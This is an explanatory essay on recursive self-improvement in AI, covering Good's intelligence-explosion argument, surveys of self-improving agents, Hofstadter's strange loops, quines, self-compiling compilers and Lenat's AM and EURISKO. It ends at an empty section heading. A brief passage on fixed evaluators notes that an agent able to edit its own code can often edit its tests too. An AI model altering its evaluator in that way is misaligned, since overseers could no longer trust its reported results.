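# Recursive Self-Improvement Through Automated AI Research: From Strange Loops to Working Systems

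## What does it mean for a system to improve itself recursively?

A system improves itself recursively when a change it makes to itself improves its performance and, as a result, its ability to make the next change. The idea dates from the 1960s, when it was a conjecture about machines nobody could build. It is now a practical matter for AI companies, whose models write much of the code behind the next models.

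A system's self-improvement is recursive only when the system becomes better at making improvements. People often confuse this with a system improving something else, as when a program speeds up a database, or improving itself in other ways.

### The parts of a modern AI system

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random. During training, the network receives stretches of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word fragment. A program then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next fragment more probable. After trillions of fragments, the weights encode a great deal of grammar, factual knowledge and programming practice. Developers then usually train the model further on tasks that can be scored, such as programming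 problems whose answers a computer can check.

When someone uses the finished model, the network takes in a text and produces probabilities for the next fragment, a program picks one and appends it, and the cycle repeats. The weights normally stay fixed throughout, so a conversation doesn't change the model. A lasting improvement has to come from new weights or from changes to the software around them. Training, running and experimenting all use compute, the computing power of large numbers of specialised chips.

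An agent is a language model in a loop with tools. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, counts a model as an agent only if it can act, look at the result and continue until it reaches some stopping point, rather than answering once. The harness is the ordinary code that supplies the prompts, memory, tools and stopping rules. An agent can read and edit its harness like any other code, so the harness is the easiest part of itself for it to rewrite.

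An evaluator is whatever scores a proposed change, such as a test suite, a stopwatch, a proof checker, another model or a person. Chen and colleagues include the evaluator in their definition of self-improvement because "better" is undefined without a way to measure it.

Ordinary training does not count as self-improvement in any interesting sense. The model gets better, but human programmers wrote the procedure that adjusts its weights, and training does not change that procedure.

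### Good's argument

I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, gave the classic argument that a machine could go further. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
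3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.

Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would therefore be the last invention people need ever make, he wrote, provided that it was "docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control. Many later quotations drop this condition, but Connolly, Althaus and Skipper include it in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*.

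The three steps do not fully support the conclusion. Suppose people build a first ultraintelligent machine, M1. M1 can design better machines than people can, and people designed M1, so M1 can design a machine better than itself, M2. But the premises do not guarantee that M2 can do the same. The chain continues only if each designer can design a better designer, a premise Good left unstated.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls the missing premise the proportionality thesis. It holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The thesis could fail if intelligence has a ceiling, if more intelligent systems are not better designers, or if returns diminish. In Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, a 10% increase in intelligence yields only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%,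 and so on, for a total gain of about 21% over infinitely many generations.

Chalmers replies that the thesis need not hold for all systems or forever. If it holds for one type of system over a hundred or so sizeable steps, that could be enough for superintelligence. This is a fair answer to the objection that nothing grows without limit, but it doesn't answer the objection that returns will shrink early.

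The argument also does not require a single quantity called intelligence. Chalmers shows that it works with any "self-amplifying" capacity, meaning one whose increase brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems that have it. Programming ability is one candidate. A version of the argument based on programming is closer to current practice than Good's because today's agents already program, but it leaves open how far gains in programming carry over to other abilities.

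Recursive self-improvement is also distinct from an intelligence explosion. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a philosophical critique, breaks the claim of an explosion into a quantity, accelerating growth in that quantity, and a resulting discontinuity in human history. A system could recursively improve itself slightly and briefly without causing such a discontinuity.

### Changing, improving, and improving the improver

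In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015) draws distinctions that Good's argument lacks. He starts with plain self-modification. A computer virus that rewrites its own code to escape detection, for example, keeps the same underlying algorithm. Self-improvement also raises performance. A genetic algorithm does this by generating many candidate settings for a program, keeping those that score best and varying them again, but its procedure for finding improvements stays the same. In recursive self-improvement, the system "gets better at getting better" because that procedure improves too.

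A process can easily look recursive and then stop improving, as one of Yampolskiy's examples shows. An optimising compiler rewrites other programs so that they run faster. Applying it to its own source code creates a small version of what Douglas Hofstadter calls a strange loop, a path through the levels of a hierarchy that ends where it began. The first pass might make the compiler 20% more efficient and the second 3%, and after a few more passes there is nothing left to gain. This is probably because a faster compiler finds the same optimisations sooner but doesn't find new ones.

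Adding hardware fails the test for a similar reason. More memory may make a system run better without making it better at improving itself, though a system that engineered a faster type of memory could qualify. Similarly, a company that trains each new model with more compute than the last may get a better model every time without any recursion.

By Yampolskiy's strict standard, a truly recursive system would escape diminishing returns and replace its whole approach several times. No working example existed in 2015. The core idea is less strict: a process is already recursive in a small way if a system's first improvement helps produce its second, even if the process later stalls.

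Some invented numbers may help. Take an agent that solves 100 test problems an hour, and let it revise its own harness in rounds.

| Round | One-off gain | Steady gain, same improver | Growing gain, better improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 2 | 120 | 144 | 149 |
| 3 | 120 | 173 | 192 |
| 4 | 120 | 207 | 258 |
| 5 | 120 | 249 | 365 |

In the one-off case, the agent finds a single good change, perhaps to stop rereading files, and then no more. In the steady case, it gains another 20% in every round, while its skill at finding improvements stays the same. In the growing case, each round also makes the agent 20% better at finding improvements, so the gains are 20%, 24%, 28.8%, 34.6% and 41.5%.

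After two rounds, the steady and growing cases differ by only five problems an hour, a gap that random variation in a test could hide. Both curves also bend upward because percentages compound. The steady case grows exponentially at 20% per round, even though its improver never changes. Alignment Forum's *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a reference entry on a website for AI safety researchers, therefore oversimplifies by contrasting linear progress from ordinary improvements with exponential progress when the improver itself improves.

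A rising curve alone is weak evidence of recursion. A better check is to give the round-5 agent the original harness and see whether it finds a bigger improvement than the original agent did. This also guards against taking shrinking gains as proof that the improver isn't getting better, since gains can shrink because the easy changes have already been made.

The table is organized by round, not by month. If agents get faster and finish each round sooner than the last, progress per month will accelerate even when the gain per round is steady. Chalmers treats this "speed explosion" as logically independent of an intelligence explosion.

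### What improves, and who checks it

In a survey published in July 2026, Chen and colleagues sort the literature by which part of an AI system changes and by who decides whether the change was good. The distinctions above do not answer either question.

When the papers are grouped by what the system improves, the largest group (393) concerns behaviour in use, where a model revises a draft answer, adjusts its weights to the task at hand, or edits its harness. A revised answer helps only once, but harness edits can accumulate. Another 340 papers concern training, where a model generates the practice material or scores used to update its own weights. In 318 papers, the system improves the evaluator. Only 139 deal with the research process, in which agents propose hypotheses, run experiments and look for better algorithms. The remaining 60 cover theory, limits and safety.

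The other axis is how involved people remain. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human "on" the loop, an automatic signal scores the changes, and people audit the outcomes and control deployment. In a closed loop, the system generates, checks and applies its own changes without human review. Nearly all the papers describe systems with a human on the loop. But a single annotator classified the papers, and work inside the leading companies is included only if they publish it, so the most advanced loops may be missing.

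Chen and colleagues draw the boundary of recursive self-improvement differently from Yampolskiy. They contrast "bounded" refinement, which works against a fixed external evaluator, with an open-ended kind in which the system also alters the criteria or machinery of improvement. An agent might become steadily better at rewriting itself while a test suite it cannot change judges every version. It would meet Yampolskiy's requirement that the improver improve, but the survey's definition would count it as bounded because its evaluator is fixed.

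Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines stages of automation by who does the work. Its June 2026 essay, *When AI builds itself*, begins with 2021–2023, when people wrote all the code. From 2023, chatbots wrote short snippets for people to copy. From 2025, coding agents wrote and edited whole files, and agents now run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. In the last stage, "closing the loop", dated "20XX?", agents would build and train models themselves, and future versions of Claude could continuously improve Claude.

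This scale tracks how much of the work is handed over to AI, not how much the gains grow, and either can increase without the other. A model might design its successor unaided, and the successor might be no better at designing models. People might also keep choosing the research directions while each generation of tools speeds up work on the next. Anthropic describes this second possibility as a separate scenario and considers it the likely near future.

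It is also unclear what the "self" is. A successor model usually has new weights, so in a narrow sense Claude does not improve itself when it helps to build the next Claude. Yampolskiy noted in 2015 that a recursive system might replace most of its own source code, and suggested describing it as creating a different, better system with the same goals. The self could instead be the whole company, including its staff, chips and models. Yampolskiy calls improvement by such combinations of people and machines "indirect" recursive improvement, but doubts that it counts as self-improvement while the human scientists remain unenhanced.

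### Why people disagree about whether it has begun

The term covers all of these possibilities, and people who use it seldom say which one they mean. In *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham (2026) collects definitions from 28 publications, beginning with Good's and including two from Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Clark's "maximalist" version is a system smart enough to design its own successor autonomously, while his "prosaic" version is a compounding speedup in the productivity of AI companies. According to the Associated Press' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), some companies count any contribution by AI to improving models, while others require full autonomy.

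In May 2026, Anthropic described early signs that AI was speeding up AI research, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) called that process recursive self-improvement. A month later, Anthropic's own essay said "We are not there yet," reserving the term for a system that can develop its successor fully autonomously.

People outside the companies disagree just as much about whether recursive self-improvement is already happening. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that a kind of it has gone on for years, because people use each generation of models to write code for the next. But *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) calls it a speculative concept, and notes that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and hoped to be valued at $1.4 trillion. That commercial interest is a good reason to treat company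 claims with care, though in this case Anthropic had chosen a definition of recursive self-improvement that it did not yet meet.

Thickstun and Anthropic could agree on all the facts. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development. "Leading" meant completing most of a given task from a high-level instruction, under human supervision. If any feedback counts as recursive self-improvement, it began well before then, but under the maximalist definition it had not yet begun. The 26% figure cannot show whether the prosaic definition was met, because a share of the work at one moment does not show whether the speedup compounds.

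The choice of definition also affects regulation. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a policy organisation, Jackson considers how to distinguish routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which arrangements call for stronger safeguards.

Definitions based on full autonomy or on feedback alone leave out the improver, meaning whatever produces the improvements. Wu, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make it central in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a second survey with the same main title as Chen and colleagues'. They hold that repeated optimisation does not by itself establish recursive improvement. In their reading of the experiments, systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, improve the way they produce later ones. The experiments have not yet established self-improvement that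 reliably accelerates.

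## What is a strange loop, and how can a program work on itself?

An improver can improve itself only if it can work on its own code or design. Between 1931 and the late 1940s, Kurt Gödel, Alan Turing, Stephen Kleene and John von Neumann found ways for a system to contain a full description of itself without also needing a description of that description, and so on without end. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter later made Gödel's solution famous as the model case of a strange loop.

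### Hofstadter's loops

Hofstadter introduced the term "strange loop" in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) and returned to it in *I Am a Strange Loop* (2007). The usual example is M. C. Escher's lithograph *Drawing Hands*, in which two hands draw each other. Normally the artist is on one level and the picture on another. Congdon (2025) explains in *Book Review I Am a Strange Loop* that in the lithograph each hand is both artist and picture, and neither is on the top level. Hofstadter calls this a "tangled hierarchy".

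Hofstadter's shortest definition of a strange loop, given in *Douglas Hofstadter* on Kris Yotam's wiki, is "a level-crossing feedback loop". A thermostat is a feedback loop, since the heater warms the room and the warmth switches off the heater, but nothing in it crosses from one level to another, so it is not a strange loop.

Another of the book's examples is a canon by J. S. Bach that ends each pass in a higher key than it began. After six passes it is back in the original key, one octave up. In the comments on lukeprog's *A discarded review of Godel Escher Bach*, a post on the website LessWrong, one reader compared this to walking ten lengths of 100 metres and ending up a kilometre away. That is a fair objection to the canon as an example of a loop, but recursive self-improvement requires a similar net change, because the system must end up more capable than it started.

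Hofstadter wanted to explain how meaning and selves can arise from matter that has neither. His account of meaning begins with formal systems, which are collections of symbols with rules for turning some strings of symbols into others. The symbols have no meaning of their own, but acquire it when the strings correspond in structure to some part of reality. A string can correspond to two things at once and so have two meanings, and Gödel's proof depends on this.

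Hofstadter explains the self in a similar way. A neuron understands nothing, just as an ant knows nothing of what its colony is doing, but large patterns of neural activity act as symbols for things in the world. One of these symbols stands for the brain's owner. In the last chapter of the 1979 book, Hofstadter imagines a robot whose symbol for itself affects its decisions. The robot monitors some of its own workings but cannot follow them in full, so it cannot tell where its choices come from. Hofstadter suggests that the feeling of free will comes from this mixture of self-knowledge and self-ignorance.

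Horgan (2025), in *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza*, asked Hofstadter whether the idea of a strange loop solves the mind-body problem. Hofstadter answered that it "explains quite clearly what 'I' and consciousness are". Many readers doubt this. One commenter on lukeprog's review objected that Hofstadter explains very complex features of minds by pointing to superficially similar features of far simpler systems. Another argued that creatures with no self-awareness probably have experiences. Both objections are serious, but neither affects the mathematics.

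### Gödel's sentence

Gödel's incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, concerns formal systems for arithmetic, whose sentences are about whole numbers. Gödel found a way to make such a sentence also be about the system it belongs to.

Gödel began by turning sentences into numbers. In a simplified version of his code, the symbol "0" has the number 1 and the symbol "=" has the number 2. To encode the sentence 0=0, we raise the first three prime numbers to the numbers of its three symbols, in order, which gives 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90. Every whole number above 1 breaks down into primes in only one way, so anyone who knows the code can recover the sentence from 90. A proof is a list of sentences, so the same method can encode a whole proof as a single number.

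Checking a proof is mechanical, so a computation can test whether number x encodes a proof of the sentence with number y, just as it can test whether x is divisible by y. The system can express this relation between numbers.

1. Some formulas contain a blank, as "v is even" does. Define sub(n) as the result of taking the formula with number n, writing n itself into its blank, and working out the number of the completed sentence.
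2. Write the formula "no number encodes a proof of the sentence with number sub(v)". It has a blank, v. Call its own number b.
3. Write b into the blank. The result is the sentence G: "no number encodes a proof of the sentence with number sub(b)".
4. By the definition in step 1, sub(b) is the number of G.

So G is true exactly when G has no proof. G contains b and a recipe that, when applied to b, gives the number of G. Gödel avoids the regress this way because G doesn't have to contain a copy of itself, or even its own number, which is much larger than b.

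If the system could prove G, some number would encode the proof, and the system could verify this by calculation. It would then have proved that G has a proof, which contradicts G. A consistent system therefore cannot prove G, so G is true. If everything the system proves is true, it cannot prove the negation of G either. No consistent system with mechanically checkable proofs and enough arithmetic can settle every question about whole numbers.

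### Programs that take programs as input

In 1936 Turing showed that machines could be encoded as strings of symbols, much as Gödel had encoded sentences as numbers. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape, following a finite table of rules such as "in state 3, on reading a 1, write a 0, move left and go to state 5". This table can itself be written as a string of symbols and put on a tape. Turing designed a universal machine that takes any other machine's table and input, looks up the rule that applies at each step, and does what the other machine would have done. Modern computers also store programs as data, so a program can read, copy or edit another program, or itself.

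Kleene's 1938 recursion theorem implies that a programmer can always write a program as though it had access to its own complete source code. More exactly, for any computable task f that takes a program and an input x, there is a program e that computes f(e, x) when run on x.

1. Let s be the operation that turns any program p into a new program, s(p), which on input x runs p on the pair (p, x).
2. Write a program q that, given the pair (p, x), computes f(s(p), x).
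3. Let e be s(q).
4. Running e on x runs q on the pair (q, x), which computes f(s(q), x). Since s(q) is e, this is f(e, x).

The operation s has the same job as Gödel's sub, which is to feed a thing its own description. When the task f is simply "print the program", the theorem promises a program that prints itself. In the language Python, two lines are enough:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
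```

The first line stores a piece of text under the name s. In that text, %r marks a gap for a quotation, \n is a line break and %% becomes a single percent sign. The second line fills the gap with a quotation of the text itself and prints the result, which is the program's own two lines. The program uses the text twice, as a template and as the material that fills it. Programmers call such a program a quine, a term from Hofstadter's 1979 book that honours the philosopher W. V. O. Quine.

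A program that can print itself can also print a changed version:

```
n = 0
s = 'n = %d\ns = %r\nprint(s %% (n + 1, s))'
print(s % (n + 1, s))
```

This prints the same program with n changed to 1. Running that program prints a third with n set to 2, and so on. If n controlled how many solutions a program tried before giving up, later versions would search for longer. That might help or waste time, but these three lines don't measure which.

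The recursion theorem also limits automatic improvers. If a program rewrites other programs and always finishes, we can choose f to be "rewrite the program, then run the result on x". Kleene's proof then gives a program e whose answers are the same before and after rewriting, so no such rewriter can improve the answers of every program. This limit is weak, because e may be useless anyway, and a rewrite can make a program faster without changing its answers.

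### Von Neumann's machine

Von Neumann asked in the late 1940s whether a machine could build a copy of itself from parts lying around it. Ordinary factories make things simpler than themselves, so it seemed that each generation would have to be simpler than the last. His design has three parts and a description:

- a constructor, which builds any machine from its description
- a copier, which duplicates any description without acting on it
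- a controller, which starts the constructor, then the copier, and finally attaches the duplicate to the new machine.

When this machine is given a description of its own constructor, copier and controller, the constructor follows the description to build all three. The copier then duplicates the description, and the controller attaches the duplicate to the offspring so that it can reproduce too. The description doesn't have to describe itself, because the machine uses it once as instructions and once as data to copy. Living cells use DNA in both ways. They translate genes into proteins, and they copy the DNA without translating it when they divide. Von Neumann worked out this logic several years before James Watson and Francis Crick found the structure of DNA in 1953.

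Mutation requires almost no extra machinery. If something alters the description, the constructor builds a different machine and the copier passes the alteration on. Von Neumann noted that most such changes would kill the offspring or make it sterile, but that some would let it go on reproducing with a new trait. His machine has no way to select useful traits, which survival does in nature and an evaluator does in an AI system.

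### A compiler written in its own language

Programmers see this kind of self-application most often in compilers. A compiler translates the source code people write into instructions a processor runs. Many compilers are written in the language they translate. For example, a compiler for the language C may be written in C. To start the process, someone usually has to write a crude first compiler in another language.

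Suppose S is the source code of a new compiler and C0 is an old compiler that can compile it. Compiling S with C0 produces C1, a working version of the new compiler. Compiling S with C1 produces C2, and compiling S with C2 produces C3. C1 and C2 may differ as machine code because different compilers produced them. But both carry out the translation that S specifies, so C2 and C3 should be identical, bit for bit. The build process for GCC, a widely used free compiler, follows these three stages and compares the last two results.

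The process has succeeded if compiling the compiler with itself once more produces an identical compiler. This test does not measure how much speed a compiler gains by compiling itself, and it does not rule out a flaw hidden in C0 that could survive into every later version.

None of these constructions needed special equipment. Every general-purpose programming language allows programs that print their own code, whether or not its designers intended it. In *LLMs and self-referentiality*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) calls the ability of computers to run programs on their own code a "free byproduct of universality". The constructions also don't improve anything. Even a text editor can edit its own source files, so an agent's ability to do this is not evidence of recursive self-improvement.

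### What stays fixed

The last chapter of *Gödel, Escher, Bach* describes a variant of chess that seems to have no fixed rules. A player may use a turn either to move a piece or to change a rule. Some rules have to govern these changes, and others could govern changes to those rules. Hofstadter imagines a series of boards in which the position on each board sets the rules for the one before it. He then merges all the boards into one, so that moving a bishop also changes the rules.

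The players still need a convention for reading a position as a set of rules, and no move can alter that convention, even though every rule now looks open to change. Hofstadter calls this the inviolate level and argues that every tangled system has one. For *Drawing Hands*, that level is Escher, who drew both hands and can't be drawn by either.

His examples from minds and computers, collected in Rutgers' *Lecture 6 Quotes*, follow the same pattern. People can change how they think, and even how they go about changing it, but their neurons work the same way throughout. A program in the language Lisp can rewrite its own code. One level down, the only program running is the interpreter, the software that reads and runs Lisp, and the rewriting is just a change in its data.

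Hofstadter's *Metamagical Themas* has a chapter on Nomic, a game invented by the philosopher Peter Suber in which a turn consists of proposing a change to the rules. Some of the starting rules are "immutable", but a unanimous vote can make them mutable, and then the players can amend them too, so no written rule is permanently protected from change. The game still depends on the players reading the rules in a shared language and doing what they require.

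Likewise, an agent that edits its own harness leaves the interpreter that runs it unchanged. With enough permissions, the agent could rewrite the interpreter too, but the processor would then be the fixed level. An AI that designed chips could change the processors its successors run on, but not the laws of physics. Some level always stays fixed while a change takes place, and which level that is depends on what the system can modify.

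A fixed base doesn't rule out self-improvement. Turing's universal machine has one unchanging table of rules and can run every possible program, so a fixed base puts almost no restriction on which programs a system can become, though it does limit speed and memory. Rutgers also quotes Hofstadter's reply to Arthur Samuel, who wrote an early checkers program that learned from play. Samuel held that a computer cannot want anything because someone else programmed it. Hofstadter pointed out that people have desires even though they didn't program themselves from nothing either.

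The more practical problem is that evaluators are usually not part of the inviolate level. The processor stays fixed because the agent cannot run without it. But a test suite is an ordinary file, and an agent that can edit its own code can often edit the tests too, unless someone has blocked its access. When researchers say a loop has a fixed evaluator, the evaluator is fixed because people chose to protect it.

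### Did intelligence need a strange loop?

Many readers of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, including Aaronson, came away believing that self-reference was the secret of intelligence, and so of AI. In September 2026 he argued that language models had refuted the idea. He wrote that they outperform most people at most intellectual tasks that are defined well enough to judge, and that nobody had to build self-reference into the network, the hardware or the training. The models can discuss themselves and Gödel's theorem, but they learned to do so from the same training that taught them about other subjects.

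Aaronson dismisses two apparent exceptions. Developers give models instructions about their role and identity, but he thinks intelligent behaviour doesn't depend on these. A model also reads its own output as it writes, which he regards as mere "dynamical feedback". He adds that the most famous uses of self-reference in logic and computing showed that certain things are impossible, such as writing a program that decides whether any given program will ever stop. He thinks the old ideas that proved right about intelligence were about prediction and compression.

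A commenter signing as "The Many" replied that Hofstadter was trying to explain consciousness, not intelligence, and that Aaronson had confused the two. This works as a defence of *I Am a Strange Loop*, but it is less convincing for the earlier *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, where Hofstadter writes in the introduction that loops in which rules change themselves are at the core of intelligence. Aaronson says Hofstadter could be right about consciousness.

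Another commenter, Alexis Hunt, accepted most of Aaronson's conclusion but thought that today's models contain more self-reference than he allowed. Models supervise the training of other models, and they can review their own drafts before submitting them. Hunt expected any deeper introspection to emerge without anyone building it in. Aaronson had already conceded that nothing in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* required engineers to design the loops, but he doubted that anyone who hadn't grown up on the book would find them a useful way to think about language models.

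He is probably right about conversation. But Hunt's example of models supervising models matters for self-improvement, regardless of consciousness, because companies set up that loop on purpose and it can affect how good the next model is. His argument also makes self-application look easier to achieve. If a model that learns to program in general also learns to work on the programs that run it, nobody has to invent a separate ability.

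Hofstadter is frightened of what language models can do, but he sees no self in what they write. He told Horgan in June 2025 that humanity was "playing with fire" and that an explosion of intelligence was "very possible", with people ending up like cockroaches or amoebas beside the successors they had designed. In a letter that Gary Marcus published in *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?*, he told a reader that he had received dozens of excited emails, full of text by language models, that treated recursion as "some kind of holy grail". He found them empty, and wrote that recursion is relevant to consciousness but not in the sense these texts use. His two reactions are compatible because a machine could design a better machine without having an "I".

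### Whose self?

Eryk Salvaggio asked in November 2026 what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. He thinks that drawing the boundary around a system helps to show what it can do. The agents in a group usually share the same training, even though the group may look like a team. If they feed only on each other's output, he argues, they will converge on the same ideas, like a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker until the sound breaks down into a howl. Hofstadter also used the example of audio feedback, which he treated as a simple relative of the strange loop.

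Salvaggio's main evidence is an experiment from the summer of 2026. Researchers gave agents the research questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and the people who wrote the papers graded the results. The agents handled the engineering but failed at most of the rest. They did not change course when an approach was clearly not working. This is good evidence against leaving those agents to do research alone. The microphone comparison is a broader claim, and it holds only if nothing new enters the loop. But an agent learns something that wasn't in its training when it runs an experiment or when a person corrects its work.

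The loops at AI companies include people, and their parts can be matched to those of von Neumann's machine. Code and training data act as the description, and a training run acts as the constructor. People do much of the controller's work, since they decide what to build and when to release it. Chips come from suppliers, much as the machine's parts come from its surroundings. The loop therefore closes only if the "self" is the whole company, which makes the claim of self-improvement much weaker. Companies were using their own products to make better ones long before AI, and if the "self" is defined broadly enough, science has been improving itself for centuries.

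### Is there a historical line?

One link between Hofstadter and work on recursive self-improvement is Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Salvaggio credits with popularising the term. Yudkowsky has called *Gödel, Escher, Bach* the best and most beautiful book ever written. According to *If anyone wants to discuss Gödel, Escher, Bach, we have a read-through*, an invitation to an online reading group, he also said that it launched his career in AI. That report is second-hand, but lukeprog also sees the book's influence in the puzzles and conversational explanations of Yudkowsky's writing.

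The technical ideas have a different origin. Good published his argument for an intelligence explosion 14 years before Hofstadter's book appeared. Programs that inspect, copy and rewrite programs rest on the work of Turing, Kleene and von Neumann. The Gödel machine, a later design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help, is named after Gödel. Hofstadter drew on much of the same mathematics to explain the self. Apart from his influence on readers such as Yudkowsky, the likeness between strange loops and self-improving AI comes from these shared sources.

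## Why did self-improving programs get nowhere for so long?

By 1950 it was clear that a program could work on its own code, yet for decades the programs that did so gained little from it. Self-improving software became something of a standing joke among computer scientists, though more in conversation than in print. They did publish their scepticism about two related hopes, that computers would write programs and that compilers would keep making programs much faster.

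The first hope was called "automatic programming". *Automatic Programming*, a University of Texas course page, notes that assemblers and compilers were once called that too, and that "automatic" has meant "more automatic than current practice". The software engineer David Parnas was harsher in his 1985 argument against an American plan for a computer-controlled missile shield, calling automatic programming a euphemism for programming in a higher-level language than programmers already had.

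Proebsting's law describes how the second hope was disappointed. Scott's *On Proebsting's Law* contrasts it with Moore's law. Chip capacity doubled every 18 to 24 months, but according to the compiler researcher Todd Proebsting, better compilers doubled the speed of typical programs only every 18 years, a gain of roughly 4% a year. He got this figure in 1998 by assuming that a compiler's optimisations made programs about four times faster and that people had been working on optimisation for about 36 years. A 2022 blog post, also titled *On Proebsting's Law*, quotes his suggestion that programmer productivity might be "a more fruitful arena".

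Proebsting's law is based on rough estimates, and it describes improvements that skilled people made to compilers by hand. There is a more precise reason why a compiler cannot keep improving itself.

### The compiler that stops gaining

Suppose an optimising compiler produces code that runs in 30% less time than code from an older compiler. The new compiler was itself compiled with the older one, so its own machine code is still slow, and it takes 100 seconds to compile its own source code.

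1. The compiler compiles its source in 100 seconds. The result is a new copy that makes the same translations but runs in 30% less time.
2. The new copy compiles the same source in 70 seconds.
3. The output of step 2 is identical to the copy that produced it, so every later build also takes 70 seconds.

The GCC check described earlier relies on this.

A faster compiler makes the same optimisations sooner. Extra speed helps it find new ones only if it searches until it reaches a time limit. Suppose each doubling of the search cuts the output's running time by another 5%. A compiler that runs in 30% less time can search 1.43 times as much, or about half a doubling, which cuts the running time by 2.6%. That gain allows slightly more searching, which cuts it by another 0.2%. Each gain helps to produce the next, as in Yampolskiy's compiler example, but each is less than a tenth of the one before.

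Yoshihiko Futamura, a Japanese computer scientist, worked out a more surprising form of self-application in 1971. A specialiser, usually called mix, takes a program with two inputs and a fixed value for one of them. It then writes a faster program that needs only the other input. Given a program that raises x to the power n, and the value n = 3, it can write a program that just computes x × x × x. An interpreter also has two inputs, a program and that program's data, so mix can specialise it too. Futamura's three projections are:

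1. mix(interpreter, program) is a compiled version of the program.
2. mix(mix, interpreter) is a compiler for the interpreter's language.
3. mix(mix, mix) is a compiler generator, which turns any interpreter into a compiler.

Neil Jones and colleagues in Copenhagen got the third projection working in the mid-1980s. The next step yields nothing new, although each step seems to yield a more powerful tool. The generator turns any program p into mix(mix, p), so giving it mix produces mix(mix, mix), which is the generator again. Specialisation can save a great deal of time, but the new program still computes only what the original program did with the same inputs.

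### AM runs dry

To get further, a program needs changes that alter what it does, and some way of choosing promising ones. Douglas Lenat, then at Stanford University, tried to use heuristics, or rules of thumb, for both. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, reports that his 1976 doctoral program AM, the Automated Mathematician, began with 115 concepts from set theory and several hundred heuristics.

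AM stored each concept as a record with labelled "slots" for its definition, examples, generalisations and so on. It also kept a list of tasks in order of priority. It took the top task and ran the heuristics that applied to it. These heuristics filled in slots, created concepts or proposed more tasks.

*Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) shows how AM's heuristics led it to numbers. One heuristic was to try a looser version of any test that rarely came out true. AM's test for whether two sets were equal took an element from one set, checked that the other set contained it, removed it from both and repeated. Two randomly chosen sets are rarely equal, so AM loosened the test by deleting the check. The new test kept removing one element from each set, no matter which, and came out true only if both sets ran out together. This tests whether two sets are the same size, and it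 led AM to the idea of number. Another heuristic was to study the inputs that give a function extreme outputs. Applying it to the function that lists a number's divisors led AM to numbers with exactly two divisors, the primes.

After about 200 discoveries, AM began to produce concepts such as numbers that are both odd and even. According to Johnson, the share of useful concepts fell from 62.5% to under 10%. Lenat and Brown's *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* describes Lenat's first explanation, which was that AM could not find new heuristics for the fields it opened up. Its heuristics suited sets, but by then it was working on number theory. Lenat tested this by adding some new heuristics by hand, and the share of useful concepts rose only slightly.

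*Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) offers another explanation. Ken Haase, a researcher at MIT, partly rebuilt Lenat's programs and concluded that a discovery program must be able to build further concepts from the ones it discovers. The heuristic that took AM from "same size" to numbers did not meet this requirement. It replaced every element of a list with the same symbol, T, so three objects became a list of three Ts. The heuristic could recognise only a few relations between lists, and the lists of Ts had no structure left for it to work on, so it was useful only once. Lenat himself named these lists "Numbers", and so supplied some of the meaning that observers saw in them.

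### Rules that write rules

Lenat began AM's successor, EURISKO, in 1976. It stored heuristics in the same way as other concepts, so heuristics could create, change and evaluate other heuristics. One heuristic applied when two slots could hold the same type of value, and it wrote a rule recommending the study of cases where the values are equal. Applied to the two inputs of a function, it produced a rule to try giving the function the same input twice. This rule leads to doubling with addition and squaring with multiplication. Lenat pointed out that the rule also suggests running an optimising compiler on itself.

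Another heuristic generated so many ideas that it used a lot of computing time. EURISKO applied this heuristic to itself and produced a version that ran only when there was time to spare. The new version was more useful, and EURISKO archived the original. This is a small but real case of a program improving its own means of improvement. Lenat doesn't report a long chain of such cases.

Nearly all the heuristics EURISKO first wrote were useless. Lenat, in *EURISKO*, explains that AM owed much of its success to a lucky match between mathematics and Lisp, the programming language he used. Many mathematical ideas can be defined in a line or two of Lisp, so a small edit to one often gives another sensible idea. Heuristics took much more code, sometimes over a page for a single condition or action, and small edits to them usually produced nonsense. Lenat then divided each heuristic among dozens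 of specialised slots, which cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to three, and useful new heuristics began to appear.

In about 500 hours of work on mathematics, EURISKO considered 1,000 new concepts. It rated 200 of them as interesting, and Lenat agreed after inspecting them. Eleven were valuable heuristics, but none of these was a powerful new rule specific to the mathematics it was studying.

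EURISKO did worse at modifying its own control code. Lenat had stored the main loop as ordinary concepts so that the program could modify it, but the modifications always led to bugs. Elsewhere in its code, the program occasionally gained some speed by replacing one comparison function with a faster one, but most such replacements did nothing useful or broke something.

### The Traveller tournaments

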